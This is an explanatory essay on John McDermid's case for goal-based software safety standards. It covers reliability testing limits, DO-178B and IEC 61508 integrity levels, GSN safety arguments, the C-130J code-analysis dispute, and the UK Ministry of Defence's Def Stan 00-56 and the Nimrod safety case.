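# John McDermid's case for goal-based safety standards, from defence software to AI

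## How prescriptive and goal-based safety standards work

John McDermid is a software engineer who has been a professor at the University of York since 1987 and specialises in the safety of systems that depend on software. According to the University of York's *Professor John McDermid*, he has advised Rolls-Royce, the UK Ministry of Defence, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA. He now directs York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which works on the safety of autonomous systems and machine learning. In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), he said he first worked on safety-critical software about 40 years earlier, when he analysed a 5,000-line program and investigated a fatal failure of a computer-controlled medical device.

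Safety standards set out what a developer must do or show before a regulator or customer accepts a system. Around 2001, most standards for safety-critical software were prescriptive. They specified the methods or development steps to use, with stricter requirements where a failure would do more harm. In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), McDermid questioned whether stricter requirements reduce risk, and set out the advantages of judging software on evidence about the finished product. A goal-based standard takes this approach. It states the outcome the developer must achieve and demonstrate, and leaves the method to the developer.

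### Why very low failure rates are hard to show

Software is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, as McDermid (2002) observed, because it is not poisonous and stores no energy. The danger comes from the machinery it controls.

Software also fails differently from machinery. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, traced software failures to design faults, which are mistakes that remain in the program until a particular combination of events triggers them. An engineer can make a bridge stronger than it needs to be, and a bridge that carries a heavy lorry will carry a light one. The same reasoning doesn't hold for a program, because two nearly identical inputs can produce quite different outputs.

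The obvious alternative is to run the program for a long time and count the failures. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how far that can go. Assume that a program fails at some constant but unknown rate, that it has already run for *t₀* hours without failing, and that the observer began with no opinion about the rate. The probability that it runs for a further *t* hours without failing is then

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

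When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running for 10⁹ hours without failure, a figure that comes from civil aviation, it would first need 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer with good prior reasons for confidence could accept less testing, but that confidence would then rest almost entirely on the prior reasons.

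Fixing software faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total running time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that cause failures only rarely.

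Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after about twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stood by the basic message. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but these tests leave doubt about the test equipment and about whatever decides which outputs are correct.

### From hazard to level to method

Standards committees worked around the problem by grading the danger and asking for development work of matching rigour. Graydon describes the usual sequence in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*. Developers assess the risks of the whole system and write safety requirements that reduce them. They assign a level to each requirement or component, then build and check the software with the rigour specified for that level.

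DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software that the American body RTCA published in 1992, works this way. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the analysis begins with the aircraft. Engineers ask what would happen if a function such as fuel management stopped working, worked wrongly or did something unintended, and they sort the consequences by severity. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is catastrophic, and regulators want it so improbable that no aircraft of the type ever suffers it.

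They take this to mean a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby gives one way to derive it. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. For none of those hundred failures to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

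Software that could cause a catastrophic failure gets development assurance level (DAL) A, the strictest. Level B is for the next most severe class of failure (10⁻⁷ per hour), Level C for the one below that (10⁻⁵), and so on down to Level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The level decides how many of the 66 objectives in DO-178B apply: all 66 at Level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. At Level A the developer must also meet 25 of the objectives "with independence" from the development team, compared with 14 at Level B (Brosgol and Comar 2010, *DO-178C*).

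The one extra objective at Level A is to meet a test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For example, a line of code might add two numbers only if X is above 0 and Y equals 2. At Level C the tests must execute every statement, which takes one test (X = 1, Y = 2). At Level B they must also make the whole condition come out both true and false, which takes two. At Level A they must also show that each half of the condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three.

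An applicant may propose another method if it serves the intent of an objective, but DO-178B mostly leaves the intents unstated. Rushby identifies three plausible intents for MC/DC: to make testing thorough, to force developers to write very detailed requirements, and to expose code that no test drawn from the requirements can reach. A substitute that only made testing thorough would lose the other two benefits, and DO-178B contains no warning about this.

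IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, gets a SIL and with it a band of tolerable failure rates. Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, reproduces the bands, one set for functions in frequent or constant use and another for functions that come into action less than once a year:

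| Level | Frequent or constant use: probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Rare use: probability of failure each time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The SIL also determines which development techniques IEC 61508 lists as "recommended" and which as "highly recommended". Graydon notes that a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission to the safety assessor.

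So a SIL is both a target for the failure rate and a label for a set of methods. According to Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, this double meaning arose because Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced integrity levels as a substitute for probabilities, which it believed made no sense for software faults, and IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels anyway. Bishop sees no technical basis for the link. One problem is that the number of faults grows with the size of the program. A process that leaves three faults per thousand lines will leave three in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program, yet the SIL and its methods may be the same for both. Testing can't establish the link either, since according to Thomas, tests can't reasonably confirm even the SIL 1 target.

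Rushby sees a similar gap in DO-178B. Its levels correspond to failure rates, but its objectives all concern correctness, and it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. Drawing on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, Rushby suggests that more evidence of correctness could raise the probability that the program has no dangerous fault, in which case it would never fail dangerously. This would give the levels a rationale, but it would not show that software developed to a particular level achieves the corresponding failure rate. McDermid questioned that link between level and risk in 2001.

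### Goals instead of rules

In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) define goal-based regulation as setting goals and allowing alternative ways of meeting them. In their example, a prescriptive rule requires a one-metre-high rail along the edge of a cliff. The goal-based version reads "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff", so whoever is responsible for the cliff may install a rail or find something better.

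*Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a research paper for the UK government's business department, uses driving to illustrate the difference between prescriptive and goal-based standards. *Inside the Pyramid* (Smith, 2022) reduces the contrast to "do not exceed 70mph" and "drive prudently". With a speed limit, the regulator has decided in advance what safe driving means, so the driver watches the speedometer and the police need only a radar gun. A duty to drive prudently leaves the driver to judge the road and the weather, and a police officer then has to judge whether the driver was prudent.

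Penny and Eaton, who worked for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, objected mainly that prescription moves responsibility to the wrong place. A company that has carried out every mandated step has done its legal duty, so if an accident follows, the fault seems to lie with the regulations and the people who set them. Rules also record the best practice from when they were written, and can later keep companies from adopting better practice. McDermid and his York colleagues also objected that nobody can go back and apply a prescribed development process to a program that already exists or is sold off the shelf, whereas anyone with access to the program can gather evidence about how it behaves.

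Both approaches have been blamed for failures. Decker reports the argument that goal-based building regulation in New Zealand contributed to a crisis of some 42,000 leaking houses, at a cost of $11.3 billion. A US presidential inquiry concluded that the regulatory system before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had produced "rule-following automatons". Neither case proves much about software. Decker also found that pure examples of either approach are rare, and DO-178B is hard to classify. Brosgol and Comar class it as prescriptive, while Rushby calls it objectives-based because it specifies what developers must achieve without telling them how.

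A developer who is free to choose the method has to explain why the result is safe enough, usually with a safety case. This is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Rushby points out that a standard like DO-178B also rests on an argument. The standard's committee presumably worked through it when deciding what evidence to require, but generally did not write it down. In a safety case, the developer writes down the argument for the specific system.

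McDermid and Tim Kelly, a colleague at York, helped to develop the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing such arguments. A GSN diagram is a tree whose top goal is the claim the developer wants to establish. This goal branches into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Notes at the side record assumptions, justifications and context.

### An example: output that arrives too late

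Weaver, McDermid and Kelly (2002), in *Software Safety Arguments*, used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw up patterns that developers could fill in for their own systems. One of their examples is software that produces the right output too late.

The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. This requires that the safety requirements are the right ones, that the developer can trace them through the whole development, and that every identified hazard of the system occurs at an acceptably low rate. The goal about hazards divides into the contributions of software, hardware and everything else. The software branch then divides into one goal for each software hazard, meaning each potentially hazardous way the software could fail.

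Software hazards come in a few types. The software may fail to provide a service or provide an unrequested one, act too early or too late, or deliver a wrong value. The developer can use the same form of argument for every hazard of a given type. A late output is a timing hazard, and the developer can deal with it in three ways.

- **The failure is absent.** The developer shows that the output can't be late. The evidence is an analysis of the code that yields its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run, together with an analysis of how the processor schedules its tasks.
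- **The failure is improbable enough.** Here the evidence is testing, combined with an analysis of the inputs that the system will meet in service.
- **The system detects the failure and handles it.** A watchdog timer, which reacts when an expected signal fails to come, may catch the late output. The developer also needs evidence that late outputs are rare enough to tolerate, for instance that they don't make the control system unstable.

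Arguments from low probability and from detection can go together. The developer picks whatever will satisfy the assessor at the least cost.

To show that a component's output is never late, the developer needs more than the component's execution time. The component has to finish within its bounds, the scheduler has to run it when it should, and the resources it needs have to be available. The components that supply its inputs must also be on time, so the developer has to show the same for each of them. How many components this involves depends on the design. If the arrival of sensor data triggers the component, late data means late output, so the argument has to cover the software that handles the sensor. If the components instead leave their results in shared memory and none of them triggers another, a slow supplier can't delay the component, and the developer can leave that supplier out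 of the timing argument. The component may then work with stale data, but that is a wrong value and belongs to another branch of the tree.

### What counts as enough evidence

DO-178B also requires the worst-case execution time, which, as Graydon remarks, nobody can establish beyond doubt. A safety case therefore needs to explain how far to trust each piece of evidence.

Weaver and colleagues sort evidence by its role. The execution-time analysis is direct evidence, because it shows that the software meets the goal. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for example that the team analysed the same version of the program that it delivered and that the analysts were competent. Reinforcement evidence, such as the safety record of systems already in service, helps the direct evidence support a more demanding target than it could alone. Each goal at the bottom of the tree normally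 needs both direct and backing evidence, and needs reinforcement only where those are too weak. The scheme still uses process evidence, the records of how a team developed its software, but mainly to support evidence about the product.

To decide whether the evidence is sufficient, the developer looks at its relevance (how directly it addresses the goal), its coverage (how much of the goal it addresses) and its independence (how far the items rely on different approaches). Coverage percentages mean little until the developer has listed everything on which the goal depends. Suppose that a component depends on four resources, among them input buffers and device registers, and that two analyses each deal with two of the four. Each analysis covers 50% of the goal, but if both deal with the same two resources, half the goal still has no support.

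Methods of checking software can be more or less independent of each other. Static analysis and testing differ in concept, since one examines the code and the other runs it. Tests on a desktop computer and tests on the final hardware differ only in mechanism, so they are less independent. Even methods that look very different may both give wrong results if they start from the same faulty chart of the program's control flow.

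Weaver and colleagues used this to derive a replacement for SILs and DALs. Under it, every safety-critical goal should have at least two items of evidence that are independent in concept, and preferably in mechanism too. A goal that is only "safety-related" needs just one item, because more than one such goal has to fail before a hazard arises. The group thought this was more logical than using levels and much easier to explain.

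The Civil Aviation Authority did not go that far. SW01, its goal-based rules for air traffic software, grew partly out of an early version of the York ideas and makes the same distinction between direct and backing evidence. But it has five levels of its own, which grade how rigorous the regulator expects the argument and evidence to be. The higher levels require a second, independent argument because, according to Penny and colleagues, reliability claims based on testing stop being convincing once the average time between failures exceeds about 10⁵ hours.

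In 2002 the York framework was still a proposal, which Weaver and colleagues called unconventional and had not yet validated against existing standards. It also did not specify how much confidence a given set of evidence justifies. In other work Weaver suggested four "safety assurance levels" for this purpose, with tables for combining them. For example, two conceptually different premises at level 3 could support a conclusion at level 4. Graydon found that Weaver offered no evidence that the tables are sound, a criticism close to the one McDermid had made of the standards.

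## Do stricter development levels produce safer software?

Stricter levels require more work, which is justified only if the resulting software is safer. McDermid questioned whether it is in his 2001 paper, and he and D. J. Pumfrey raised similar doubts that year in *Software Safety: Why is there no Consensus?*. According to Weaver and colleagues, the doubts extended to the value of MC/DC, the test criterion that Level A of DO-178B adds to the requirements of Level B.

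The question applies even to standards that don't attach failure rates to their levels. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote a warning in DO-178C, the 2011 successor to DO-178B, that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". But a developer who pays for Level A expects dangerous failures to be rarer than they would be in a Level B program.

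The obvious test is to compare how software developed to each level performs in service. Weaver and colleagues listed three obstacles to this: investigators find it hard to detect software failures in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the required level of safety is so high that dangerous failures should be extremely rare. Analysts can instead count the faults in finished code, but Thomas (2021) noted that there is very little published data on those either.

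### The Hercules analysis

The figures in this dispute come from the Lockheed C-130J, a version of the Hercules transport aircraft with new electronics and a lot of new software. Britain's Ministry of Defence was about to take delivery, which prompted a detailed third-party assessment of the safety-critical programs, described by Granville and Harrison (1998). The assessors used static analysis of the code and its documents. Analysts can use this method to find places where a program might read a variable before its value is set, for instance, or to check each path through the code against the specification.

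Lloyd's Register led the work and analysed about half the software, and Aerosystems analysed the rest. They covered only Levels A and B, because analysing everything on the aircraft would have cost too much. Dewi Daniels, a team leader at Lloyd's Register at the time, described this arrangement in a mailing-list thread, *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019).

*Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) brought the results to other safety engineers. Thomas quoted its main figures in 2003, giving one anomaly per 6 to 60 lines of C and one per 250 lines of SPARK. An anomaly is any discrepancy in the code or its documents, whether or not it affects safety. SPARK is a restricted version of the programming language Ada, designed so that tools can check programs rigorously. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, and there was no significant difference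 between Levels A and B.

At the SPARK rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain about 400 anomalies, and if 1% of them mattered for safety, four would. A C program of the same length would contain roughly 1,700 to 17,000 anomalies, of which 17 to 170 would matter at the same percentage. The 1% is an average over all the programs, so it may not hold for SPARK. Thomas also reproduced German's list of safety-related anomalies, which included warnings that the software never sent, misleading data on displays and a safety check that ran too late.

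German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, gave a fuller breakdown. The article doesn't name the aircraft, but Daniels identified it as the C-130J. These are the figures for the three languages that matter most here, with kLOC standing for a thousand lines of code:

| Language | Lines per anomaly | Anomalies per kLOC |
|---|---|---|
| C, worst | 2 | 500 |
| C, average | 6 to 38 | 26 to 167 |
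| C, best (automatically generated) | 80 | 12.5 |
| Ada, worst | 20 | 50 |
| Ada, average | 40 | 25 |
| Ada, best (automatically generated) | 210 | 4.8 |
| SPARK, average | 250 | 4 |

The worst C program, with an anomaly every two lines, lies well outside the range that Thomas quoted.

German used the comparison of levels to argue against relying on tests. Level A, unlike Level B, requires MC/DC testing, yet static analysis found similar anomaly rates in both. German concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves these anomalies in place. Thomas concluded more broadly that the practices required at higher SILs had not affected defect rates.

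### What the analysts counted, and when

Daniels thought the data could not support German's conclusion. Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, pointed out that the analysts had used about seven categories of anomaly, from faults that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in supporting documents. In many cases they had also done their work before the developers finished testing. By 2019 Daniels objected more firmly, writing that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification, so the figures could not show how well that verification works.

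Daniels had analysed the C program behind the most alarming figure in German's table, 500 anomalies per kLOC. Its code didn't match the design, and the design didn't match the requirements. Daniels later heard that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The engineer checking compliance for the US aviation regulator rejected the program during certification, and another supplier provided a replacement.

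When another engineer asked whether all the code had been untested, Daniels acknowledged that some of it might have completed the process. Thomas, who had relied on the figures for years, wrote in the same exchange that if the data were as poor as Daniels said, German's article was grossly misleading and "it certainly misled me".

*SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the SPARK tools, gives a different account of the timing. It describes Aerosystems analysing the software after the aircraft was certified and finding significant safety-critical errors in Level A code. That would reflect much worse on DO-178B. Daniels is the better source on the half that Lloyd's Register analysed, but knew the Aerosystems half less directly, and the brochure mentions only Aerosystems. However, the brochure is sales material, and its numbers are suspiciously round. It gives Ada code ten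 times the error rate of SPARK, and C ten times the rate of Ada. German's averages put Ada at about six times the rate of SPARK, and C at between one and seven times the rate of Ada.

German reported surprising amounts of dead code (code that can never run) in programs developed to Levels A and B, which fits Daniels's account. MC/DC testing ought to expose dead code, so a Level A program that had completed its tests should have had little left. Either the tests had not yet been done or they work badly, and German published nothing that shows which.

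If most of the code was untested, we can learn very little from comparing Levels A and B. The two levels differ only in MC/DC and in how many objectives require independence, and MC/DC can't remove anomalies before anyone has run the tests, so even a firm believer in DO-178B would expect similar anomaly rates. Comparing Level A with the much less demanding Level D would be far more informative, but the analysts didn't look at Level D. German also gave anomaly rates by language rather than by level, so readers can't judge how large a difference the analysis might have missed.

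Thomas's conclusion about SILs goes even further beyond the data, because the suppliers of the Hercules programs worked to DO-178B, while SILs belong to IEC 61508.

The comparison between languages holds up better. Daniels, who had helped to develop a SPARK tool and later worked for Praxis, agreed that the SPARK program had a much lower anomaly rate than the average Ada program, which had a much lower rate than the average C program. But there was only one SPARK program, and Lockheed had specified it in precise mathematical tables and built it with help from Praxis, so its low rate may not be due to the language alone. The best automatically generated Ada was almost as good. Suppliers also differed a lot, and the best C program had a lower anomaly rate than the average Ada program.

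This spread supports McDermid's case better than the lack of difference between levels does. All the programs were intended for the two strictest levels, yet their anomaly rates ranged from 4 to 500 per thousand lines of code. Even without the program that the regulator's representative rejected, the average rates for C still reached about 40 times the SPARK rate. A buyer could infer little about the state of a program's code from knowing that it was intended for Level A or B. Full verification might have narrowed the gap, but the Hercules figures don't show by how much.

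### From faults to failures

Well-made software has far fewer faults on delivery than German's table might suggest. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) reports that he, McDermid, Thomas and Peter Amey of Praxis agreed in 2004 that good practice of the time left less than one defect per kLOC in delivered code. Praxis had done better. It measured 0.22 defects per kLOC (about six defects in total) in a 27,000-line system that advises on helicopter landings on ships, and 0.04 per kLOC (about four in total) in a 100,000-line smart card project. Daniels thought the Hercules figure of four anomalies per kLOC was consistent with such results, because it included trivial anomalies and came from unfinished software.

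These figures show that some development methods work very well, but not that prescribed levels do. Ladkin argued that nobody had demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development process model and product quality.

A low fault count also doesn't necessarily mean a low failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Ladkin cites Edward Adams's analysis of design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A program with many such faults could fail less often than one with a single fault in a common operation.

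Counting faults in code may also miss the ones that matter most. Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. Static analysis of code is poorly suited to finding wrong requirements because, as German acknowledged, it can show how well code complies with its requirements but can't prove that the requirements are right.

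### DO-178B's record in service

The evidence for DO-178B from airliners is stronger than the evidence against it from the Hercules. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, at least where airlines and airspace met North American or Western European standards. (Flight-control software played a part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019.) Software had also prevented accidents, as systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground had largely eliminated a type of crash that used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

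Rushby thought that DO-178B probably deserved some of the credit, but saw other possible reasons. The industry investigates every accident and incident and learns from them. New airliners resemble old ones, and major changes come 10 or 20 years apart. A small number of experienced companies build the systems, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus supervise them closely. Rushby worried that some of this was already weakening as companies outsourced software to places without the same safety culture.

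Rushby also doubted that Level A was as effective as the absence of crashes might suggest. The estimate starts from the chance that a program is "perfect", meaning that it has no dangerous fault:

*P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect)*

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on testing to show that its probability of failure is below about 10⁻³. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on a low probability of imperfection. A failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would then require that probability to be about 10⁻⁹.

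Rushby found that hard to believe. Software had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, even though the programs had run for far fewer than 10⁹ hours. The real failure rate might therefore be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft makers also test their complete systems heavily, beyond what DO-178B counts, and this testing could plausibly hold the second factor below 10⁻³. On those assumptions, Level A might deliver a probability of imperfection of only about 10⁻⁴.

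These are rough estimates, and Rushby made none for Level B. The safety record reflects the whole system of aircraft certification, so it can't show whether moving up a level makes software safer, which is McDermid's narrower question.

### How to test a standard

Holloway and Johnson suggested in *Reducing Our Ignorance* that, for any particular standard, one could probably find a respected expert who thinks meeting it justifies no confidence at all and another who thinks it justifies confidence beyond a reasonable doubt.

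In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway describe a workshop they organised in 2014 to work out how to settle such disagreements. Both worked for NASA and thought little was known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. A good safety record didn't persuade them, because careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe systems without the one causing the other.

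Researchers would first have to decide what it means for a standard to "work". A standard might reduce uncertainty about whether a system is safe, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent developers out of the market or give certifiers the power to demand improvements. Whether it works can depend on which definition they choose. For example, if Daniels's account of the worst Hercules program is right, DO-178B kept out an incompetent supplier, regardless of any difference between Levels A and B.

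At the workshop, McDermid returned to the question from 2001 and proposed that researchers could go through reports of bugs, incidents and accidents to see whether dangerous faults are rarer in software developed to higher levels. If they aren't, the levels don't serve their purpose, but even if they are, the standard's highest level might not be good enough. The study would need comparable records, and one company may log every defect while another logs only those it finds after the first round of testing. Much the same problem spoiled the Hercules comparison.

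Experiments would be better at establishing cause and effect. For example, a researcher could plant faults in a program and measure how many of them reviewers find with a particular inspection method. But students may not perform like professionals, professionals are hard to recruit, and volunteers have time only for small tasks. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to test the theory behind Rushby's estimate. The theory starts from confidence that software is free of faults and derives a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failure.

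The case for prescriptive standards is therefore weaker than their users tend to assume, but this doesn't support goal-based standards. Nobody had shown that a program with a good safety case fails less often than one developed to Level A. Weaver and colleagues planned to compare their framework directly with existing standards, and said that the European Space Agency expected to run comparative experiments if the first phase of its work with them succeeded. Such comparisons face the same problems of rare failures and confidential data, and are harder still because each developer may choose different methods under a goal-based standard. Graydon and Holloway suggested testing particular combinations of methods, which they called recipes, because the results would apply wherever developers used them. Such tests could identify good recipes for a goal-based project, but wouldn't show that developers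 who are free to choose will pick them.

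## What happened when UK defence adopted a goal-based standard

The UK Ministry of Defence has used a goal-based standard since the end of 2004, which is the nearest thing to a trial of McDermid's approach. The standard put the approach into real contracts, but there was no comparison group.

The ministry had issued two interim standards in 1991. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* explains that 00-55 governed the procurement of safety-critical software, and 00-56 governed hazard analysis and the safety classification of computer systems. Def Stan 00-55 in particular became a focus of the British dispute over formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a program and prove that the code matches the specification.

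Issue 3 of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004, replaced this approach. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, explained that suppliers now had to justify their systems with safety cases containing explicit arguments and compelling evidence, and no longer had to follow set processes. On 29 April 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete. According to Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, people expected 00-56 to provide the software guidance they would now need.

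In November 2005, McDermid presented the new standard's history, philosophy and requirements at an engineering seminar (McDermid 2005, *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 3*). The University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering* lists him as lead author of the 2017 revision of 00-56 and as a contributor to a revived 00-55. York wrote that document to demonstrate the influence of its research, so the document's broader claims need some caution.

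### The case for the change

Tim Kelly, McDermid and Rob Weaver discussed the approach in *Goal-Based Safety Standards: Opportunities and Challenges*, a 2005 paper for a system safety conference in San Diego. Hamilton expected the new 00-56 to give suppliers more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf components.

Catherine Menon, Richard Hawkins and McDermid gave a related reason in a paper in *Safety-Critical Systems* (eds. Dale and Anderson, 2009). The ministry wanted its standards to be "as civil as possible, and only as military as necessary". A supplier could therefore use DO-178B for aircraft software, a railway standard for signalling software, or a special approach for a system with no civilian equivalent. So in practice, much of the freedom that a goal-based standard gave suppliers was to choose among existing standards, including the kind McDermid had criticised.

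Hamilton also warned early on that both suppliers and buyers would need new skills, and described producing a goal-based standard for software as a challenge in itself.

### Who decides what is sufficient

Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), clarified the text and removed the "interim" label. The contractor had to produce a safety case with evidence that was compelling and, where possible, objective. The amount and quality of evidence had to match the risk, the complexity of the system and how unfamiliar the circumstances were. The evidence also had to be diverse, so that an error in one item would not undermine the whole argument.

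Issue 4 left the contractor and the Duty Holder to agree on how much evidence was enough. The Duty Holder was a ministry official with specific responsibilities for the system's safety. They had to agree that every risk was tolerable or better and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If they couldn't agree, they had to negotiate with the help of an independent arbitrator acceptable to both.

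The ministry could choose whether to appoint an Independent Safety Auditor to check the work. The contract could have the contractor employ the auditor, but the Duty Holder could then reject any candidate without giving reasons.

This check is weakened because both sides have reasons to accept a thin argument. The buyer wants the equipment in service and the supplier wants to be paid. A prescriptive standard still requires judgement, but the committee that writes it makes many of the judgements in advance, when no particular delivery date depends on them. However, the committee makes them without knowing anything about the particular system.

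Issue 4 also contained many prescriptive requirements. Contractors had to write a safety management plan, keep a log of hazards, appoint a project safety manager and set up a safety committee. Even its definition of "safe" included meeting any relevant prescriptive safety requirements. It mainly left open the choice of engineering methods and evidence.

### York's attempt to supply the missing guidance

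The freedom soon caused difficulties. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, including McDermid and Kelly, acknowledged a lack of clear guidance on judging how software contributes to the safety of a system. They gave the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter. The ministry's project team had struggled to determine whether its engine control and cockpit display software was safe. Issue 4 didn't create this problem, since the ministry had ordered the helicopters in the 1990s, but it lacked guidance on how to solve it.

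The ministry funded the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, a centre for defence software, and asked it for guidance. This led to the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software* (2009), which had one strand for managers and one for engineers. It contained no explicit instructions for developers on how to build software, because that would have contradicted the goal-based approach.

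According to Menon and colleagues, a software safety argument has to show that the safety requirements are valid, traceable and met, much as in the York patterns of 2002. It also has to show that the software and its development are good enough for the evidence to be trusted, with no basic errors such as division by zero and with proper version control.

When the argument or evidence falls short, the uncertainty or lack of information that reduces confidence is called an "assurance deficit". One example is a claim that a function is free of faults in all ten of its modes of operation, backed by evidence for only seven. This example comes from the paper in Dale and Anderson, which also lists questions about the quality of each piece of evidence, such as how easily someone could reproduce it and how likely it is to contain errors.

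Some deficits are almost inevitable, so York applied the ALARP idea to confidence. A developer may leave a deficit in place if closing it would cost far more than the benefit is worth. The group called this ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practical". The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because the benefit of another analysis depends on what it would find.

When managers review a safety argument, they can let development continue, require further safety work, send part of the work back, or move the project into a "containment" phase. Containment is for deficits that nobody has a workable plan to fix, and it can end with cancellation. Technical experts such as the safety auditor advise, but the final decision may rest with management.

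One criterion for accepting an argument is that it provides "adequate assurance". The guidance suggests comparing the argument with those from similar projects, which helps only once good examples exist. So York gave the ministry a much better procedure for making a decision and a vocabulary for explaining it, but no general threshold for sufficient evidence. The guidance probably couldn't have set one without becoming more prescriptive.

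### Why some firms refused

Some firms refused to work to Issue 4, partly because of who carried responsibility for risk. Their concern is understandable, because Issue 4 required the contractor to show that risks were ALARP, and the Ministry of Defence counted "loss of defence capability" among the costs to weigh against reducing risk further. A manufacturer can estimate the cost of another safety device but is badly placed to decide how much military capability to give up for it. The risk also depends on how the armed forces use the equipment.

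A defender of goal-based standards could reply that the fault lay in how the ministry divided responsibility, which it could correct without abandoning goals. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement organisation, lists the Duty Holder's role and ALARP among the matters considered in the review that led to Issue 6. Issue 6 kept the goal-based approach. The current text states that only "accountable persons" can judge whether a risk is ALARP and tolerable, and that an accountable person nominated by the ministry retains responsibility for the risk to life.

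This doesn't fully answer the objection. Goal-based regulation is meant to put more responsibility on the developer, as Penny and colleagues wanted, so a firm that feels legally safer following a fixed list of steps has a reason to dislike any standard that does this.

### The Nimrod safety case

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

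The case is weak evidence against the new 00-56 in particular. The organisations involved drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, so most of the work came before Issue 3. It also covered an old aircraft whose design they could not easily change, and the fatal hazard involved leaking fuel and hot pipework, not software.

It is much stronger evidence about safety cases in general. A team that has to argue that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough. The finished document can then give false confidence, especially if it is long and few people read it critically. Prescribed hazard analysis can be careless too, but a safety case is supposed to show whether the evidence justifies the conclusion, and here it did not.

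York's researchers responded to this problem by proposing a separate argument about confidence, in which developers would have to explain why each piece of evidence deserves trust. The university presents this as a remedy for weaknesses that Haddon-Cave identified, and accepts that the conclusions of a safety case are always open to challenge. The 2009 guidance also calls for proof that someone has searched for evidence against the argument. Issue 4 already required contractors to investigate in-service data that might refute the safety case.

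These safeguards are useful, but the same team could write the confidence argument just as complacently. The safeguards work only if someone competent and independent reads the result and can reject it. In 2010, after the Review, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying more independently.

The Review did not reject structured safety arguments. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation* quotes the Review's description of the notation as "a useful structured way of presenting a complex safety argument". York also reports an estimate from Adelard, which sells software for drawing such arguments, that 75% of British military aircraft have a safety case in this notation. The estimate does not show whether the notation has made those aircraft safer.

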